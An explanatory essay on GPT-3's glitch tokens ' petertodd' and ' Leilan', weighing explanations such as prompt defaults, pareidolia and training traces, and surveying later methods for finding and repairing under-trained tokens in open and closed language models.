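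Many of GPT-3's glitch tokens got the same default definitions. Asked for a typical definition, davinci or davinci-instruct-beta described ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as a person outside the dominant culture, ' Adinida' as a person who is not a Christian, and ' サーティ', a fragment of "thirty-one" from Puzzle & Dragons, as a person who does not belong to a particular group. Several of these match GPT-J's definitions of random points word for word. Such a model probably writes them when it has to define something it can't identify.

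The defaults for a missing word are ordinary things like clergymen and coins, with few villains or goddesses among them, so ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' seem to have added something. But the defaults depend on the prompt. A commenter on the first post had already found that a prompt about a coded language for a machine's inner goals produced "a sentient being" even with the list of tokens left empty. Nobody established the defaults for the prompts that matter most here, "Which character from the Bible is most closely related to..." and "... is the archetype of".

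### Patterns in the reader

Another objection is that a person who reads thousands of completions will see meaningful patterns in noise, as people see faces in clouds, a tendency called pareidolia. In *Phallocentricity in GPT-J’s bizarre stratified ontology*, Watkins described a random point in GPT-J's embedding space with an unusual number of neighbours whose definitions concerned holes or sexual degradation. A commenter replied that there was "a huge amount of room" to find whatever pattern caught the eye.

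Watkins, replying as mwatkins, said he was well aware of the danger. He said he had run hundreds of these experiments at random points and found the theme of holes everywhere in small numbers, which gave him a baseline for recognising one cluster as unusually dense. This is a reasonable defence of the GPT-J work, where he archived the samples and counted keywords, but most of the ' Leilan' and ' petertodd' material had no such baseline. Of the interviews, he wrote that it "remains to be decided" how far he had fallen prey to pareidolia.

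He was already interpreting the tokens in Jungian terms in the comments on the early glitch-token posts, where he wrote that anyone interested in Jungian shadows should start with ' petertodd'. He also admitted that he found it hard not to treat the model like a subject of psychological study. He then used the word "archetype" in his prompts, which made archetypal answers more likely.

After a long conversation with GPT-4 about the outputs, Watkins asked it to write letters as Carl Jung describing the phenomenon. The letters identified ' petertodd' with the shadow and ' Leilan' with the eternal feminine. He thought they reproduced his own view almost independently, but an imitation of Jung would be expected to find archetypes, so the letters were not an independent check on his interpretation.

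*Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* has the same weakness on a larger scale. One of its prompts began "The archetypes ' Leilan' and ' petertodd' represent, respectively", which strongly suggests a pair of opposites. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o summarised the completions, and their summaries all described complementary opposites in all three models studied, with Leilan feminine and spiritual and petertodd masculine and practical. Ordinary associations of the names Peter and Leilan could account for the genders.

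The ' petertodd' in these summaries is rarely a Shadow. In the smallest GPT-2 he is a ruler or patriarch, and in GPT-J he is often a capable coder or project manager. The largest GPT-2 is closest to GPT-3 because it sometimes makes him a villain, though it more often makes him an ordinary, stubborn man preoccupied with money. When the summarisers compared the models, Claude Sonnet judged the conflict between the pair to be greatest in the largest GPT-2, while Claude Opus saw the starkest contrasts in GPT-J. Separate requests for twenty words associated with each name, which did not mention archetypes, produced more of the hostile associations and some connected with Bitcoin. These results are better evidence of something specific to ' petertodd' in these models, but they also lacked a made-up name for comparison.

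### The explanations against the observations

The four explanations are not exclusive, and each is good at explaining something different.

| Observation | Archetype directions | Untrained starting values | Traces of a few texts | Prompts and defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 fails to repeat the tokens | No | Yes | Yes | No, it copies most strings |
| Bitcoin appears with ' petertodd', Mesopotamia with ' Leilan' | No | No | Yes | No |
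| davinci-instruct-beta matches ' petertodd' with villains from many stories | Yes | Possible, but any theme would be | Partly, if the texts were hostile | Untested |
| text-davinci-003 links ' petertodd' with AI, but not "petertogg" or ' gmaxwell' | Only loosely | Possible | No known source | Not by themselves |
| ' Leilan' is a goddess in both davinci and text-davinci-003 | Yes | Unlikely, if they trained separately | Yes | Partly, where the prompt says "archetype" |
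| ' petertodd' is a hero in text-davinci-003 | Only with help from later training | Possible, if the base models differ | Possible | Yes, it praises most names |
| text-davinci-003 replaces ' petertodd' with ' Leilan', ' Skydragon' or ' sqor' | Not ' sqor' | Yes, if rare tokens share a region | Partly | No, it keeps made-up names |

Traces of training text, helped by the prompts, are the simplest explanation of ' Leilan'. They explain details that an archetype doesn't, such as the dragon and the Syrian city, and they also explain the goddess, since the game character is already one. No explanation of ' petertodd' is as good. The Bitcoin material must come from training, but the villains could come from hostile texts, an accident of the embedding, or the way davinci-instruct-beta answers questions about an unfamiliar name. An archetype direction would explain the villains neatly, but not the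 heroic ' petertodd' or most other glitch tokens.

Pressman's suggestion of making new glitch tokens could be used to tell these explanations apart in an open model. A researcher could add a few hundred tokens with random embeddings, train some on a few dozen hostile texts and others on neutral ones, leave the rest untrained, and ask the model the character questions about each. If the model described the untrained tokens as Satan as often as it did ' petertodd', the villain would be a default, whereas if it did so only for tokens trained on hostile texts, the villain would be a trace of those texts. The archetype hypothesis would gain the most support if the neutral tokens fell into a small set of recognisable figures, each stable across many different prompts. The experiment would not show which process happened in GPT-3. For that, Watkins asked OpenAI to publish at least the GPT-3 embeddings,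 which would show whether ' Leilan' lies closer to the names of goddesses than other rare tokens do.

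## 2024 to 2026: under-trained tokens after GPT-3

OpenAI never released the GPT-3 embeddings that Watkins asked for, but for open models, embeddings soon became the quickest way to find under-trained tokens. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins looked for these tokens near the centroid of the embeddings. This worked in GPT-J but not in GPT2-xl, where the glitch tokens are far from the centroid. Land and Bartolo instead started from how training affects a token that never occurs.

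### Finding the tokens from the weights

Their method has three steps:

1. They check the tokenizer by converting each token to its string and tokenizing the string again. If a different result comes back, ordinary text can't produce the original token, so they set it aside. They also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character, since many characters take several bytes.
2. They score the remaining tokens by their embeddings.
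3. They prompt the model with the most suspicious 2%, using repetitive prompts after which an ordinary token would be very likely to come next. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

The score in step 2 depends on whether the model has separate tables for input and output. If it does, weight decay has usually shrunk the input embeddings of absent tokens, so the score is simply the embedding's length. In a model with a single table, Land and Bartolo use the direction that the output rows of absent tokens share. They take some tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later use, and average their rows to get a reference vector u. The score for a token with row e is its cosine distance from u:

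distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

If u is (3, 4), the row (6, 8) has distance 0 because it points the same way, although it is twice as long. The row (4, 3) has distance 0.04, and the row (4, −3) has distance 1 because it is at a right angle to u.

Land and Bartolo checked the scores on OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. The scores tracked how often each token appeared in training, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. They also ran step 3 on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. Testing only the top 2% would have caught 175 of those and missed about one in twelve. Rumbelow and Watkins had no comparable estimate of how many tokens their search missed.

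Land and Bartolo applied the method to 24 open models and found under-trained tokens in all of them, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

| Model | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 103 / 999 | 0.20% |
| GPT-J | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
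| Gemma 2B (Google) | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B (Alibaba) | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

The first three models share GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-2 XL, which trained on the kind of text used to build the tokenizer, has the fewest bad tokens. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' failed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. The usual explanation predicts this pattern, but it can't fully account for the counts, because the two Gemma models have the same vocabulary and very different counts. The Qwen figure is probably too low. More than four in five of the tokens tested there failed, so others likely fall just below the 2% cutoff.

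StarCoder2, an open model for computer code, gave the clearest evidence about where such strings come from, because the text used to train its tokenizer is also public. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document that shows how long a Java variable name can be. Several Swiss German words came from one file of solutions to a word game, so a single document can be enough to put a string into a vocabulary.

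*From Where Words Come* (2026) used Land and Bartolo's software on a smaller StarCoder2 model and found that 44% of its under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them. It recommends limiting the influence of large code repositories on the tokenizer. *MUTANT* (2025), which worked on Indian languages, filled the last 10% of the vocabulary with tokens that span several words. Far fewer tokens then had embeddings close to those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. Both proposals would affect the rare strings at the end of the vocabulary, where ' Leilan' appears in GPT-3's vocabulary.

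The method needs the model's weights, so Land and Bartolo could not run it on closed models. Instead, they tested closed models on suspect tokens from open models with a related vocabulary, such as Llama 3, which extends the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. GPT-4o uses a different vocabulary and has its own bad tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

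### Other tests and a wider definition

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, collected 7,895 glitch tokens and built a detector called GlitchHunter. It links tokens whose embeddings are close together and searches the resulting network for dense clusters. The method is a more systematic version of what Rumbelow and Watkins had found by accident, and it also depends on glitch tokens having embeddings near one another.

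*GlitchMiner* (2024) drops that assumption and searches for tokens that leave the model undecided about what to write. Its measure is entropy:

H = − sum of p · log₂(p) over all possible next tokens

Entropy (H) is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, and about 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Glitch tokens had higher entropy than normal ones on average across the models compared. This supports Rumbelow and Watkins's guess that near-ties between tokens made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature 0.

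Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) found in *GlitchProber* that glitch tokens change a model's attention patterns (how much it draws on each earlier token) and the values in its middle layers. They then adjusted those values to reduce the damage.

By 2026 some researchers were using a much wider definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it, and count its characters, and counted a token as a glitch token if it failed any of the three tests. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed, including 22,026 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

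The tests account for most of that gap. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, and between 15% and 29% of the failures were on counting alone. Llama 3.1 70B also had about 6,000 fewer failures than the 8B model, which has the same vocabulary, so the tests partly measure how capable the model is. Most of these tokens probably have little in common with ' petertodd'.

Tang and colleagues then showed that much of the trouble comes from the token itself rather than the string. In their example, a model gives a relevant answer about "fort awesome", an icon library, but describes a fort-building game when it receives "fortawesome" as one token. Deleting the merges that create bad tokens fixed 37% of them in Llama 3.1 8B but broke almost 10% of normal tokens, because longer words are built from the same pieces. For example, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also stops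 the tokenizer from assembling "Infrastructure".

They got better results by leaving the tokenizer alone and replacing only the bad token's ID with the IDs of several ordinary tokens that spell the same string. They tried different splits for each token and kept one that passed their tests. This fixed 85% of the bad tokens on average, without changing the models' weights.

When ChatGPT's vocabulary changed in February 2023, OpenAI had also changed the model, so the effect of the token could not be isolated. Swapping the numbers inside an open model would isolate it. However, Tang and colleagues tested repeating, spelling and a few practical tasks, so their results don't show what would happen to a character such as petertodd.

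They also cite two reports that the problem persists, a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens in GPT-6 and a LessWrong post about glitch text from Claude Opus 5. A loop is weak evidence of a bad vocabulary entry, since language models can also get stuck repeating ordinary text.

### ' davidjl', ' ForCanBeConverted' and DeepSeek

The glitch token ' davidjl' carried over from the old vocabulary to GPT-4's. In June 2023, Willison noted that GPT-4 treated it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when asked to repeat it. OpenAI learned a new list of merges for GPT-4's vocabulary, so the counting user's name must have been frequent in the new text as well. The wrong answers share letters with the right one, so GPT-4 had apparently learned some of the spelling. Martin Fell, a LessWrong user, recalled that this was the only old glitch token to carry over, but that is true only of the more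 dramatic ones. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* found ' practition' in the newer vocabularies too.

Fell had searched for new glitch tokens in May 2023. In *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, he tested tokens 70,000 to 97,999, a range he chose because ' petertodd' was about three-quarters of the way through the old vocabulary. He gave ChatGPT lists of 200 tokens to repeat and compared the results automatically. He published 38 tokens that it typically could not repeat and 11 more that it seemed to take for a different word each time.

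' ForCanBeConverted' gave the most variable results. Fell made ten identical requests to repeat it at temperature 0 and got ten different messages. Its number is 80369, and the next two tokens are ' ForCanBeConvertedToF' and ' ForCanBeConvertedToForeach'. As with ' TheNitrome' and ' TheNitromeFan', the neighbouring numbers suggest that the short string almost always occurred inside the longer one, so it would hardly ever have appeared as a separate token in training.

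In a later comment, Fell said that when he asked for stories, he tended to get a fairly formulaic one with a random word, such as "impossible", "innovate" or "imaginate", in place of the token. He found this less interesting than GPT-3's behaviour. He suspected that training on human feedback had pushed the model towards inoffensive stories, and that a base model would have been more revealing.

In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* described a similar search of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, and of r1, the reasoning model built on it. Its author removed the Chinese and other non-standard tokens, which left 70,698 of the 128,000 in the vocabulary, and twice asked the model to repeat each remaining token. Several tokens had a loose theme.

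| Token | Model | Typical substitutes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ' davidjl' | GPT-4 | "jndl", "jspb", "JDL" | Similar letters |
| ' ForCanBeConverted' | GPT-3.5 | A different word each time | None |
| 'everydaycalculation' | DeepSeek-V3 | "percentcalc", "FractionCal" | Tools for learning maths |
| 'kasarangang' | DeepSeek-V3 | "°C", "temperature", words with K | Temperature and first letter |
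| ' Nameeee' | DeepSeek-V3 | Arrows, emoji, "MR" | Depends on the prompt |

'kasarangang' means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. The author thought that the link to temperature came from Cebuano Wikipedia, where "moderate" often describes the weather. If so, the model learned the subject of the few texts that contain the token without learning the word. GPT-3 may have come to associate ' petertodd' with Bitcoin in the same way. The preference for K also resembles the way davinci-instruct-beta often replaced ' petertodd' with words beginning with N, although 'kasarangang' does begin with K.

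DeepSeek's reading of the token ' Nameeee' depended on the prompt. When asked "Who is John Nameeee?", it took the name to be John McCain, John the Baptist or several other things. When asked to add ' Nameeee' to itself, it sometimes read the token as a fraction or as the number one. The author concluded that the model largely inferred the meaning of the emptiest tokens from context. The same process could make a villain out of an unknown name in a question about characters, but davinci-instruct-beta kept choosing villains from one source after another, whereas DeepSeek's guesses followed the prompt.

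### Whether any later token has a character

No one has reported a token in these later models that reliably evokes a person or a god the way ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' did. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because the searches by Land and Bartolo and by Fell, and the DeepSeek search, all tested whether a model could repeat a token. A repetition test would have found ' petertodd' in GPT-3 but shown little of the villain. Watkins found most of the villain's traits with poems, stories and hundreds of character questions.

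The kind of model matters too. The villain was clearest in davinci-instruct-beta and davinci, while Fell and the DeepSeek author used chat models, which are trained much more to answer politely. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of V3's base model, so anyone with enough computing power could ask it the character questions. Such a search would need to test many glitch tokens and compare them with made-up names, because one villain among a thousand tokens could easily be an accident.

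The closest later case comes from OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Lennart Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the public weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models to pick out unusual tokens that GPT-5 also has. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word for "people", so it had learned roughly what the token meant. Finke's catalogue of oddities also includes 'CHKERRQ', part of the name of a function in the programming language C. When asked for a poem using it, GPT-4o mini wrote "creepily" about the word "terminate". The innocent string 'DeliveryDate' similarly led to sinister themes in GPT-3, but Finke did not report how often 'CHKERRQ' had this effect or compare it with other tokens.

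Finke's main experiment is more useful for judging how much a model can learn from a rare token. He took about fifty Chinese tokens with unusually long embeddings, mostly phrases from gambling and adult websites, and asked GPT-5 to translate each one four times. It translated a little over a third of them correctly every time, and Finke concluded that those phrases must have appeared in its training text. A commenter objected that an embedding's length reflects many things besides how often the token occurred, but this mainly affects how Finke chose the tokens, since GPT-5 could hardly translate a token that never appeared in its training text. GPT-5 had evidently learned the meaning of some junk tokens and not others, and the same may have been true of GPT-3.

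### Attempts to reproduce the two characters

Most attempts have used GPT-2, which anyone can run and which has the same token for each name as GPT-3. Fell hoped to use it to trace how a model processes glitch tokens internally. 'GoldMagikarp' behaved much as it had in GPT-3, but Fell found that GPT-2 understood "pretty well" that ' petertodd' was a cryptocurrency figure. He thought it also understood ' Leilan', but was less sure. This disappointed him because the tokens he most wanted to study were not glitchy enough. His result for ' petertodd' agrees with the Bitcoin chat others had got from GPT-2.

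In the comments on *The “spelling miracle”*, another user proposed training GPT2-xl on stories about petertodd and Leilan. He had GPT-3.5 write the stories with "Magdalene" in place of "Leilan", which he said GPT-3.5 was barred from mentioning, and planned to put ' Leilan' back afterwards. Training on such stories would teach the model the two characters, so it could not show whether the model already had them. It could help show how few stories are enough to attach a character to a token.

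The largest published attempt to find the characters in other models is *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, which found opposites partly because its prompts asked for a pair of archetypes. Phi-2 could also be tested, because it uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which encodes ' petertodd' as one token. But like GPT-2 and GPT-J, Phi-2 is far smaller than davinci and was trained on different text, so not finding the characters there would not establish why GPT-3 had them.

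Watkins later moved away from the original prompts. He first studied how GPT-J defines arbitrary points in its embedding space, then turned to the Leilan Dataset, whose later responses come from Claude models that never received GPT-3's token.

GPT-3 has been withdrawn, so nobody can test it directly by asking the Bible question about "petertogg" or adding a control to the "archetype" prompts. Researchers can still use the saved completions to answer some questions. Some of Watkins's files include completions for randomly chosen tokens beside those for ' petertodd'. Someone could sort these texts without seeing which token produced them, then count how often each token led to a villain. Watkins did not make this count. It would test the early models, but only on the prompts he used.

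Companies that train on web text have probably collected Watkins's accounts, which have been public since 2023, along with many comments on them. A newer model usually receives "petertodd" as several ordinary tokens, which it can connect with anything in its training data about the name. If it then describes petertodd as a dark trickster and Leilan as a goddess, it may be repeating text from LessWrong. The made-up control, "petertogg", is also partly affected because it appears in the same write-up.

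A cleaner experiment would use models whose training text ends before February 2023, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, or models whose training text is public, such as OLMo. With OLMo, a researcher could search the data for the 2023 posts and count every mention of the two names before prompting the model. OLMo has a different vocabulary, so the researcher would have to look for characters in its own under-trained tokens. This would test whether models tend to associate characters with such tokens, without relying on two names that people have already written about extensively.
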